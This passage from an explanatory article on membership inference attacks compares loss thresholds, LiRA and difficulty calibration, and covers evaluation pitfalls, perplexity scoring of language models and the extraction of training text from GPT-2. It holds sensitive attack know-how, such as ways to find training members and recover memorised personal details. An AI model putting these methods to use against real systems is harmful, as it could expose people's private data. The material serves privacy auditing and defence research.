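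Adversarial regularization lowered the best attack's accuracy from roughly 68% to 59%, but it also lowered the model's own accuracy by four to six points. Song and Mittal got nearly the same protection by stopping an ordinary model's training early, and that model was about as accurate on unseen data as the regularized one. So defences, like attacks, need to be compared with a simple baseline.

A weak comparison can also exaggerate the value of extra access. Nasr and colleagues' attack uses the target model's gradients, which requires access to its weights. On CIFAR-100 it scored 74.3%, against 67.7% for their neural attack without the weights, so the weights seemed to add more than six points. Song and Mittal's confidence thresholds scored 73.7% without the weights, which reduced the gap to 0.6 points. On Texas100 the apparent benefit fell from 5.3 points to 0.5. A large benefit remained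 only on Purchase100, where the attack with the weights scored 73.4% and the thresholds scored 67.1%.

### When members are rare

All these accuracies are for cases where half the candidates are members. If an attacker searched a list of names from a whole city for the few hundred patients in a hospital's training set, a far smaller share of the candidates would be members.

The loss threshold's best result from Yeom and colleagues, on CIFAR-100, had a true-positive rate of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.14. If an attacker tests 10,000 candidates, of which 1% are members, the attack correctly flags 99 of the 100 members but also flags 1,386 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 99 of the 1,485 flagged candidates, about 7%, are members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 88% of the flagged candidates would be members. The attack's membership advantage, the difference between its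 two rates, is 0.85 in both cases because neither rate depends on how common members are.

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues measured this effect in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. They attacked a classifier trained on 10,000 shopping records from Purchase-100X, an enlarged version of Purchase100, and looked for the highest precision the loss threshold could reach.

| Non-members per member | Precision of guessing | Best precision of the loss threshold |
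|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 33% | 57.6% |
| 10 | 9% | 21.2% |

When there are ten non-members for every member, nearly four in five of the records the attack labels as members are non-members, although its advantage barely changes. On a set of news articles, the best precision fell from 57.9% to 12.2%, which is little better than guessing.

### Choosing a threshold for a goal

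Yeom and colleagues used the average training loss as the cut-off, which isn't tuned to any particular goal. Jayaraman and colleagues let the attacker choose a goal, such as finding as many members as possible with at most 1% false positives. The attacker trains one shadow model, finds the cut-off that best meets the goal on that model, and applies it to the target. The attack still makes only one query per example.

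The results for Purchase-100X, with equal numbers of members and non-members, show how much the choice matters.

| Cut-off | Loss value | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Advantage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.00010 | 63.7% | 29.9% | 0.34 | 68.1% |
| Chosen for precision | 0.00037 | 95.5% | 35.3% | 0.60 | 73.0% |
| Chosen for advantage | 0.00060 | 99.2% | 37.3% | 0.62 | 72.7% |

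Replacing the average loss with a cut-off chosen for precision lets the attack identify another 32% of the members while wrongly flagging only another 5% of the non-members. A new attack with an advantage of 0.5 would therefore beat the original loss-threshold attack but lose to the version with the better cut-off.

No cut-off could meet the goal of 1% false positives. About 960 of the 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so any cut-off that labels some records as members also mislabels nearly 10% of the non-members. Jayaraman and colleagues' own attack, Merlin, does better at this goal. It adds a little random noise to the record 100 times and counts how often the loss goes up, on the theory that training leaves members near a local minimum of the loss. With a target of 1% false positives, it found 4.2% of the members with a precision of 85%. Yet Merlin's highest advantage was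 only 0.21, a third of the loss threshold's. Merlin is therefore better than the loss threshold for identifying a few members with confidence, but not for classifying every record.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison tests both attacks on the same target model, with the same members and non-members, the same access, and the same performance measure. It sets their thresholds without using the test labels. Published comparisons often don't meet these conditions. *SoK* (2023) tested 15 attacks in 588 scenarios and found some published comparisons "quite misleading". *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* attributes conflicting results to inconsistent set-ups and measures.

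A new attack's reported lead can disappear when it and the baselines are run on a common test set. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to identify which source code files a language model had trained on, with the loss threshold as one of three baselines. One team reported an AUC of 0.66 in its own tests, about 0.06 above the strongest baseline. The organisers then ran all the attacks and baselines on their own machines, using files the entrants had never seen. The team's attack scored 0.591 and the loss threshold 0.594.

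The winning entry reached 0.773, but it also read the model's internal activations, so its score doesn't show how much of its lead over the loss threshold comes from that extra access. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) is easier to interpret in this respect because it tests its new attack and the loss threshold on the same models, with the same 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

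Small differences between attacks also need an error estimate. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the loss threshold and five newer attacks on language models of several sizes. The loss threshold had the highest AUC at every size, between 0.506 and 0.513, but the standard error was about 0.013. None of the six attacks was reliably better than guessing, so these results can't be used to rank them.

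Setting an attack's threshold with the test labels makes the attack look more accurate than it is. Jebreel and Sánchez measured the effect on LiRA, a stronger attack that uses shadow models to assess each example separately. They tested it against a well-trained CIFAR-10 classifier. When they set a very strict threshold using the target's own labels, every example LiRA identified as a member was one. When they set the threshold using shadow models instead, precision averaged 91% if a tenth of the candidates were members and 67% if one in a hundred were.

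The choice of measure can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. On a less carefully trained CIFAR-10 classifier, Jebreel and Sánchez found that a single threshold for all examples had an AUC of 0.60, ahead of 0.56 for a version of LiRA that needs less computation. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the single threshold identified 0.1% of the members and this version of LiRA identified 3.3%.

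### When the baseline is too weak

Doing worse than the loss threshold counts heavily against a new attack, but doing better doesn't show that the attack is strong. Li and Zhang studied services that return only the predicted class. Their attack trains a copy of the target model on the target's answers and then thresholds the copy's loss. On one CIFAR-10 model, it had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the correctness rule, which labels an example a member if the model classifies it correctly. That rule was a fair baseline for such a service, but a very weak one, because it mislabels every non-member that the model classifies correctly.

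The baseline gives a yes-or-no answer, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. An AUC of 0.815 therefore implies a gap of about 63 percentage points between the model's training and test accuracy, far more than a carefully trained classifier has.

The same mistake makes defences look better than they are. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five defences with versions of LiRA adapted to each one, and measured leakage only on the most vulnerable examples. They found about ten times as much leakage as standard evaluations had suggested. They also describe an absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. It would pass any test that averages over a large dataset, even if the test used a strong attack.

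The loss threshold is especially easy to beat at low false-positive rates. On Jebreel and Sánchez's CIFAR-10 classifier, it found 0.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which is no better than flagging one example in a thousand at random. A new attack that found 1% of members would do ten times better and still miss 99% of them. The full version of LiRA, with 256 shadow models, found 10%.

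## What does a single threshold miss?

Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, after examining which examples the loss threshold gets wrong. They introduced it in the paper in which they recommended measuring attacks at low false-positive rates. Their target model was the CIFAR-10 classifier from the earlier sections, on which the loss-threshold attack is right about 60% of the time at the best cut-off.

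An attacker who wants to be sure that a picture is a member would start with the pictures that have the lowest loss. Only 48% of the lowest 1% (500 pictures) were members, which is slightly worse than guessing. All the pictures in the highest 1% were non-members. The attack is therefore good at ruling out membership but very poor at establishing it. It did no better than guessing at any false-positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it found none of the members.

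An attack can have 60% accuracy and still be poor at identifying members. Suppose that, given 100 members and 100 non-members, a cut-off flags all the members but also 80 of the non-members. Its balanced accuracy is (100% + 20%)/2 = 60%. It beats chance only because it rejects the 20 non-members whose loss is too high for a training image.

Sablayrolles and colleagues had noticed the same asymmetry two years earlier, in a small model that classified pictures as trucks or boats. Pictures with a high loss were fairly easy to identify as unseen, but a low loss could belong to either a training picture or an unseen one.

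### Why low false-positive rates matter

Balanced accuracy counts a missed member and a false positive as equally bad. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers often care about only one of these errors. Their example is data extraction, in which an attacker generates a lot of text from a model and then uses membership inference to pick out the passages the model memorised. Missing a passage only makes the attacker's collection smaller, but every false positive adds text that was never in the training data.

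They also object to averaging over people. One attack might always be right about a known 0.1% of users and guess about everyone else, while another is right with probability 50.05% about every user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but the first seriously breaches the privacy of a few users and the second is useless. The AUC doesn't reveal the difference either, because it is close to 0.5 for both.

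Carlini and colleagues found that the precision figures in some earlier papers corresponded to false-positive rates between 3% and 40%. Their own tests use much lower rates, including 0.1%, which allows 25 false positives among 25,000 non-members, and 0.001%, which allows none.

### Why easy examples look like members

A single cut-off treats a given loss as equally good evidence for every example. To test this, Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For any picture, they could then compare hundreds of losses from models trained with it and hundreds from models trained without it. The pictures differed in two ways:

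- Inlier or outlier: an inlier has a low loss even on models trained without it, while an outlier has a high loss on those models.
- Easy or hard to fit: training on an easy-to-fit picture brings its loss very close to zero, while a hard-to-fit picture keeps a noticeable loss even when it is in the training set.

A picture can have either property without the other. The losses in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern.

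| Kind of picture | Typical loss as a member | Typical loss as a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier, easy to fit | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Inlier, hard to fit | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Outlier, easy to fit | 0.01 | 3 |
| Outlier, hard to fit | 1 | 4 |

Training lowers the easy-to-fit outlier's loss by a factor of 300, so its membership should be the easiest to establish. But a cut-off high enough to flag it at 0.01 also flags the easy-to-fit inlier, whose loss is 0.002 as a non-member. Lowering the cut-off to between 0.001 and 0.002 doesn't help much, because an easy picture's loss can vary by more than that gap from one model to the next. A loss of 3, however, is good evidence against membership for any of these pictures, because no member in the table has a typical loss above 1.

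*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* describes the same pattern in a classifier trained on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes. The members that LiRA identified most confidently had a low loss on the target model but a high average loss on models trained without them. Training had moved their losses from the high tail into the range of easy images, where a single threshold can't distinguish them from non-members.

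This explains why the share of non-members that the loss threshold rejects predicts a classifier's vulnerability well. When training moves more hard pictures out of the tail, the hard non-members left there stand out more. Across ten kinds of image classifier and four datasets, the share of rejected non-members predicted LiRA's true-positive rate with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points.

Carlini and colleagues also created outliers by adding 1,000 unusual pictures to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. For each picture, they measured the gap between its losses on models trained with and without it, relative to the spread of those losses. Correctly labelled pictures from another collection were somewhat easier to detect than ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels were far easier. A model is unlikely to give a wrong label a high probability unless it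 has memorised that particular picture.

### A threshold for each example

The obvious remedy is to compare an example's loss with the loss it would normally have. This is difficulty calibration. Sablayrolles and colleagues derived a version of it from their theory of the best possible attack:

score = τ(x) − loss on x,

where τ(x) is the typical loss of example x on models trained without it. A higher score is stronger evidence of membership.

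To estimate a separate threshold τ for each CIFAR-10 picture, the researchers trained 30 models on random halves of 30,000 pictures. Each picture was in the training set of about 15 models, and its threshold was the value that best separated its losses under those models from its losses under the others. The attack's accuracy rose only from 77.1% with a single threshold to 77.6%. The estimated thresholds were all close to one central value, so the researchers went back to a single threshold for their next experiment.

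Accuracy was the wrong measure for this improvement. Carlini and colleagues ran the same method on their own CIFAR-10 classifier. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 1.7% of the members, while the single threshold found none. However, its balanced accuracy was lower, at 56.3% compared with 59.4% for the single threshold.

Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed a simpler score:

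score = average loss on reference models − loss on the target model.

Their reference models train on separate data, so the attacker can prepare them before knowing which examples to test. Most of their experiments used just one reference model. The table shows some of their results. "Augmented" means that training also used altered copies of the pictures.

| Data | AUC, raw loss | AUC, calibrated | Accuracy, raw loss | Accuracy, calibrated |
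|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 0.542 | 0.648 | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 71.2% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.603 | 0.690 | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.903 | 91.1% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.557 | 54.2% | 54.5% |

An attacker with access to the target model's weights can avoid training a reference model from scratch. Watson and colleagues continued training the target model on other data until it had partly forgotten its original training set, then used the result as the reference. On CIFAR-10, this attack reached an AUC of 0.708, achieving a little over half the improvement that an ordinary reference model gives.

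Accuracy may fall on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because calibration discards some of the useful information in the raw loss. According to *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024), calibration greatly raises the scores of some non-members with medium or high losses. Suppose the hard-to-fit outlier from the invented table is a non-member with a loss of 3 on the target model and an average loss of 4 on the reference models. Its calibrated score is 1, far above the 0.001 that an easy-to-fit inlier would get as a member, even though its raw loss of 3 would have ruled it out. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) therefore trains a classifier on both the raw loss and the calibrated score, together with the example's label and information about similar examples.

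Subtracting an average also ignores how much an example's loss varies between models. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this by setting each example's cut-off from the distribution of its losses on reference models trained without it. For a 5% false-positive rate, the attacker sets the cut-off so that 5% of those losses fall below it. Very low rates require many reference models. With 256 of them, the strictest cut-off that still has one loss below it corresponds to a rate of 1/256, or about 0.4%.

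Ye and colleagues also explain why a single threshold works as well as it does on average. If the target model and the example are both drawn at random, the best test is approximately a constant threshold on the loss, under assumptions that may not hold in practice. When an attacker targets one particular record, the record is fixed and only the training set and the training run vary, and the best threshold then depends on the record.

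### From thresholds to a likelihood ratio

Carlini and colleagues treat the attack as a choice between two hypotheses: that the target model's training set contained the example, or that it didn't. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the best test for this. At any given false-positive rate, the highest true-positive rate comes from a cut-off on the likelihood ratio:

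Λ = (likelihood of the observation if the example is a member) / (likelihood of the observation if it is a non-member).

Ideally the observation would be the entire target model, but nobody can calculate how likely training was to produce one particular set of weights. LiRA uses only the model's loss on the example:

1. The attacker trains reference models on random samples from the population, half of them with the example in the training set and half without.
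2. The attacker queries each reference model on the example and converts the probability p of the correct label to φ = log(p/(1 − p)), a conversion known as logit scaling.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the φ values from models trained with the example and another to those from models trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the target model, computes its φ, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.
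5. If this ratio is above the cut-off, the attacker answers "member".

Logit scaling is needed because neither the probability nor the loss follows a bell curve. Confident models' probabilities cluster just below 1, but their φ values are spread out. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become φ values of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Fitting a bell curve to the φ values lets the attacker estimate how rare an extreme value would be without observing one. Carlini and colleagues matched the method of Ye and colleagues with 400 times fewer models.

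In this invented example, LiRA and the loss threshold rank two pictures in opposite orders.

| | Easy-to-fit outlier | Easy-to-fit inlier |
|---|---|---|
| φ on models trained with it, mean and standard deviation | 6 and 1.5 | 7 and 1 |
| φ on models trained without it, mean and standard deviation | 1 and 2 | 6.8 and 1 |
| φ on the target model | 5 | 7.5 |
| Loss on the target model | 0.0067 | 0.0006 |
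| Likelihood ratio | 7.9 | 1.1 |

The inlier's loss is less than a tenth of the outlier's, so a loss threshold would flag the inlier first. But models trained without the inlier are nearly as confident about it, and its likelihood ratio of 1.1 is almost no evidence of membership. The outlier's φ is about eight times as likely if the outlier is a member as if it is not.

This is the online version of LiRA, which has to train new models for every new batch of examples. An offline version uses only models trained without the example, and measures how often such a model would have a φ at least as high as the target's. That would be 2.3% of the time for the outlier above and 24% for the inlier. For images, both versions also query mirrored and shifted copies, because training usually includes such copies.

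Carlini and colleagues added these parts to the loss threshold one at a time. The table shows the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on two image datasets and on the hospital and shopping records from earlier sections.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Texas | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| + a threshold for each example | 1.7% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 2.7% |
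| + logit scaling | 1.9% | 2.8% | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| + bell curves and likelihood ratio | 5.6% | 24.1% | 33.2% | 4.1% |
| + several queries per picture | 8.4% | 27.6% | – | – |

The attack needs a separate threshold for each example. Without one, logit scaling and extra queries raised the share of CIFAR-10 members found to only 0.1%, no better than guessing. Logit scaling can even make the attack worse when used without the bell curves. The score of Watson and colleagues found 1.3% of the CIFAR-10 members, and the same additions raised this to 7.1% in the offline version.

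Even LiRA's positive predictions become unreliable when members are rare. If one candidate picture in a hundred is a member, then at a true-positive rate of 8.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only 46% of the pictures LiRA flags are members.

The results in the table come from 256 reference models for each dataset. Carlini and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so all 256 took about 26 hours of computation. Using more than 64 models helped little, and 16 came close to the full attack if all examples shared one estimate of the spread. The attacker also doesn't need to know exactly how the developer trained the target. The attack worked nearly as well when the reference models only had a similar design, or when their training data didn't overlap with the target's.

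Jebreel and colleagues classify any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally heavy, and the loss threshold as light. They consider an attack disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target. This objection is stronger for an outside attacker than for a developer auditing a small classifier, who already has the data and the training code. But even a developer is unlikely to train a very large model another 256 times for an audit.

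### How much survives careful training?

Jebreel and Sánchez think that LiRA owes its reputation partly to tests on models that were too easy to attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier by the original recipe and found that its accuracy was only six percentage points lower on unseen pictures than on training pictures. But its average loss was 71 times higher on the unseen pictures, because it was extremely confident about the pictures it had trained on. Accuracy doesn't reflect that confidence, since a correct answer counts the same whether the model gives it a probability of 60% or 99.99%.

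They then trained a second classifier with stronger measures against overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and more varied alterations to the pictures. For a third, they combined such measures with transfer learning, adapting a model already trained on ImageNet.

| Training | Accuracy on unseen pictures | Test loss / training loss | LiRA, true positives at 0.1% | LiRA, AUC | Single threshold, true positives at 0.1% | Single threshold, AUC |
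|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 0.76 | 0.10% | 0.60 |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 0.66 | 0.11% | 0.56 |
| Transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.57 | 0.11% | 0.53 |

The third classifier is the most accurate of the three, and LiRA finds a twentieth as many of its members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the single threshold was already no better than guessing, so it couldn't get worse. But its AUC fell most of the way to 0.5, so even its modest average success had depended on an overconfident target.

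These results also rely on cut-offs set with the target's own labels, which make LiRA look better than it is, as explained in the previous section. With a very strict cut-off set using reference models, LiRA's precision on the transfer-learning classifier averaged 71% when one in ten candidates was a member and 49% when one in a hundred was.

The pictures LiRA flagged as training members also changed when Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole experiment 12 times with different random seeds. At the strictest setting, it flagged 4,833 pictures in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. According to *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), the offline version is similarly inconsistent, although it avoids the extra randomness of models trained with the example. LiRA's ranking of pictures was steadier. On average, 83% of the most vulnerable tenth in one run were also in the most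 vulnerable tenth in another. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore recommend using LiRA to rank examples by risk rather than to identify a definite set of vulnerable ones.

The loss threshold is attractive as a quick check because it is consistent and takes little compute, but its lowest-loss pictures will include many of the same easy non-members each time. A score near 50% could mean that the model leaks very little, or that it leaks a lot about a few outliers that a single threshold can't find. A poor result from LiRA is better evidence of privacy, and such results now look more common on well-trained classifiers than the original paper suggested.

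The original findings weren't only a product of how Carlini and colleagues trained their models, though. They also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that another researcher had trained and published, and identified about 5% of one classifier's members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Some of their own models had identical accuracy gaps but differed a hundredfold in vulnerability, and more accurate models tended to leak more. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the ratio of test loss to training loss was a useful guide to vulnerability. Across 41 training set-ups, the logarithm of this ratio had a correlation of 0.77 with LiRA's true-positive rate.

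A little noise in training can also stop LiRA. Carlini and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with the standard method for differential privacy. At one limit on each example's influence, a small amount of noise lowered LiRA's AUC from 0.644 to 0.525 and the model's accuracy from 78.5% to 77.1%. The formal guarantee at that noise level had an ε above 5,000, which is too weak to be meaningful in practice, so the result shows protection only against the attack they tried.

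### Classifiers beside a language model

Carlini and colleagues also ran most of these attacks on a language model. They split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into a million sentences and trained a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on half of them, going through the data 20 times. The table compares the results with those for the two image classifiers. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

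| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 | True positives at 0.1%, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 59.4% | 78.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shokri's shadow-model attack | 59.6% | 74.5% | – | 0.3% | 1.6% | – |
| Merlin | 59.4% | 76.9% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Song and Mittal's threshold for each class | 59.5% | 77.3% | – | 0.1% | 1.4% | – |
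| Threshold for each example, from models with and without it | 56.3% | 69.1% | 65.7% | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Reference models' average loss minus target's loss | 59.1% | 70.1% | 65.4% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Cut-off from the range of reference losses | 60.3% | 76.9% | 65.5% | – | – | – |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 82.6% | 65.6% | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

On the classifiers, balanced accuracy does little to reveal the loss threshold's weakness. The loss threshold has a balanced accuracy of 78.0% on CIFAR-100, higher than every other attack except LiRA, but it finds none of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about the most unusual tenth of the pictures. This lowers its balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 53.5%, but it finds 2.2% of the members at the same false-positive rate.

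On the language model, the loss threshold fails even on average, with an accuracy of 50.0%, no better than guessing. The losses do contain information about membership, since all four methods that calibrate for difficulty reach about 65% using the same losses. The threshold probably misses it because sentences differ much more in how predictable they are than in how much training lowers their loss. A common phrase that the model never trained on can easily have a lower loss than a rare name that it trained on 20 times.

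*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* reports that in GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the losses of members and non-members have nearly symmetric distributions, without the heavy tail of non-members that image classifiers produce. On classifiers, the loss threshold was useful mainly for ruling out the examples in that tail. On these language models, most of the remaining signal is a small shift in each text's average loss, which an attacker can measure only by knowing what loss to expect from a model trained without that text. Even then, the evidence about individual sentences is weak. On WikiText-103, LiRA found only 1.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, barely more than the simpler calibrated attacks.

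## What changes when the loss belongs to a language model?

On WikiText-103, the loss threshold did no better than guessing, although the losses contained information about membership. The explanation involves what a language model predicts and how the losses on hundreds of predictions are combined into one number.

### From next-token probabilities to the loss of a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. To generate text, an autoregressive model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. To score an existing text, an attacker instead looks up the probability that the model gave, at each position, to the token that actually comes next.

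The chain rule of probability combines these into the probability of the whole text:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens and the vertical bar means "given". Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, define the training loss as the negative logarithm of this product. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

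total loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given all the tokens before it. Each term is a classifier's cross-entropy loss, with the next token in place of the class label. Two more steps give perplexity:

average loss = total loss / n,

perplexity = exp(average loss).

Take a text of four tokens, to which the model gives these probabilities in turn:

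| Position | Probability of the actual token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The total loss over the four tokens is 4.605, and half of it comes from the third token. The average loss is 1.151, which gives a perplexity of 3.16. Raising the product of the four probabilities, 0.01, to the power −1/4 gives the same perplexity. A model that chose evenly among about three tokens at every step would have roughly this perplexity.

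### One ranking under several names

The exponential function is increasing, so a text's average loss is below a cut-off c exactly when its perplexity is below exp(c). For example, a cut-off of 1.2 on average loss labels the same texts as members as a cut-off of 3.32 on perplexity, and the four-token text falls below both. The two scores rank any set of texts in the same order, so they have the same ROC curve and the same AUC. The LOSS attack in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) is therefore the same as the PPL attack in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025).

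Loss and perplexity can rank texts differently once an attack subtracts a second value to correct for how hard a text is to predict. Duan and colleagues subtract a reference model's loss, while He and colleagues subtract perplexities. Suppose one text has a perplexity of 10 on the target model and 12 on the reference model, and another has 100 and 110. The second text looks more like a member by the difference in perplexity (10 against 2), but the first does by the difference in loss (0.18 against 0.10).

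The names also vary in meaning between papers. *Noisy Neighbors* (Galli, Melis and Cucinotta, 2024) defines "perplexity" as the average loss, without the exponential, which would give the four-token text a perplexity of 1.151. The difference in definition doesn't affect a ranking, but a cut-off copied from one paper to another could be badly wrong.

Using total loss instead of average loss changes the ranking of texts, because the total grows with length. A 50-token text with an average loss of 3 has a total of 150, and a 100-token text with an average loss of 2 has a total of 200. With a cut-off of 175 on the total, the attack would label the shorter text a member and the longer one a non-member, although the model predicts the longer one better. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect. The average still depends on how the model splits text into tokens, which varies between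 models, so a cut-off tuned on one model may not suit another.

### How a text differs from a labelled picture

To attack an image classifier, the attacker needs a picture and its correct label. To attack a language model, the attacker needs only the text, because each token serves as the label for the tokens before it and then becomes part of the input for the next prediction. But most sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. After "We all", a good model divides its probability among "love", "know", "need" and many other words, and it will often rank the actual word second or tenth without having made a mistake. The gap attack, which treats every correctly classified picture as a member, therefore has no obvious counterpart for a paragraph.

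The score also averages the losses of many predictions, often hundreds, whereas a classifier makes only one. Averaging is useful if training lowered the loss of every token slightly, because random variation between tokens partly cancels. It works badly if the model memorised only a short stretch. Suppose a 200-token passage contains a ten-token phone number, and training on the passage lowered the loss on each of those ten tokens from 5 to 0.5. That drop is very strong evidence that the phone number was in the training data, but the passage's average loss falls by only 45/200, or 0.225. Two passages can easily differ by more than that just because one has a more familiar subject. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes an attack that uses only tokens the model predicts with low confidence, on the grounds that strong signs of membership are concentrated there.

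Stock phrases, legal boilerplate and lists that follow an obvious pattern are easy to predict, so they have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. Wu and Cao (2025) warn in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* that a perplexity threshold risks many false positives because a well-trained model also predicts unseen text accurately. Images that are easy to classify cause false positives too, but the problem is worse for text, as the WikiText-103 result suggested. Galli and colleagues add that a threshold may separate text that resembles the training data from text that doesn't, rather than members from non-members.

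A picture is an obvious unit for a training example, but with text someone has to choose what counts as one example. Each training example for GPT-2, the OpenAI model in the extraction study, was a whole webpage, but attackers usually test much shorter passages. Duan et al. took documents of more than 100 words and cut them to at most 200. He et al. cut theirs to 32 words so that length wouldn't affect the comparison, and *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) used 32, 64 or 128. A passage cut from the middle of a document also loses the text that came before it in training, so the model has less context for predicting the opening words.

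Even with a fixed unit, members and non-members can share much of their wording. Duan and colleagues took held-out texts from the Pile, a large public training collection, and measured what share of their seven-word sequences also appeared in the training texts. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 39.3% for arXiv papers and 76.9% for code from GitHub. These texts were non-members by the usual definition, but the model had trained on a good part of their wording. They also changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in member texts, and existing attacks confidently classified the altered copies as non-members, although a privacy auditor or copyright owner might well care about a near-copy.

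Some researchers have chosen larger units for this reason. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), recent attacks add up the weak evidence from many texts to decide whether a whole dataset was in the training data. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) uses the entity as its unit instead, arguing that this is closer to people's concerns in privacy and copyright cases.

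The last difference is how often the model trains on each example. The small GPT-2 that failed the WikiText-103 test had made 20 passes over its training data. Developers of large language models usually make about one pass over a far larger collection, and He and colleagues put the typical number of exposures at fewer than three per text. Each exposure lowers the text's loss a little, and the model then takes many more training steps on other texts.

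Training for a single pass also undermines the cut-off that Yeom and colleagues used, the average training loss. Training computes the loss on each batch before it updates the weights, so if every batch is new, the recorded training loss is a loss on unseen text, except where the collection contains duplicates. A cut-off set at that average would flag similar shares of members and non-members.

### Ranking GPT-2's own output by perplexity

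Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues made the first prominent use of the perplexity threshold on a large language model. They used it to extract training text from GPT-2 without knowing in advance what to look for, which is a different goal from that of the membership game.

GPT-2 was a convenient target because the model and the webpages it was trained on were public, so any personal details an attack extracted were already online. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had collected 40 gigabytes of text by following links from Reddit, removed duplicate documents and trained the model for about 12 passes over the data. The training loss was still only about 10% below the loss on unseen text. Carlini and colleagues suspected that such a small average gap could hide a few heavily memorised examples, though many people took it as a sign that language models memorise very little.

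The first version of the attack had three steps:

1. Starting from nothing but a marker for the beginning of a text, the researchers generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each. At every step the model chose among its 40 most probable tokens.
2. They computed GPT-2's perplexity on each sample.
3. They sorted the samples and inspected those with the lowest perplexity.

Memorised text did rank near the top. GPT-2 had reproduced the entire MIT licence, a standard notice included with much free software, and the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a video streaming site. The list also included Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people. But the licence appeared thousands of times in the training data, and everything the researchers identified at this stage had probably appeared there many times. The samples were also repetitive, with several hundred copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines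 among the 200,000.

Most of the false positives consisted of one repeated phrase, such as "I love you. I love you." Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model gives a very high probability to its appearing again. Nearly every token after the first few therefore has a loss close to zero, even though hardly anyone writes like this and the text as a whole ought to be improbable. A sample listing the numbers from 1 to 100 also had a low perplexity, but being able to count isn't evidence that the model memorised a particular page.

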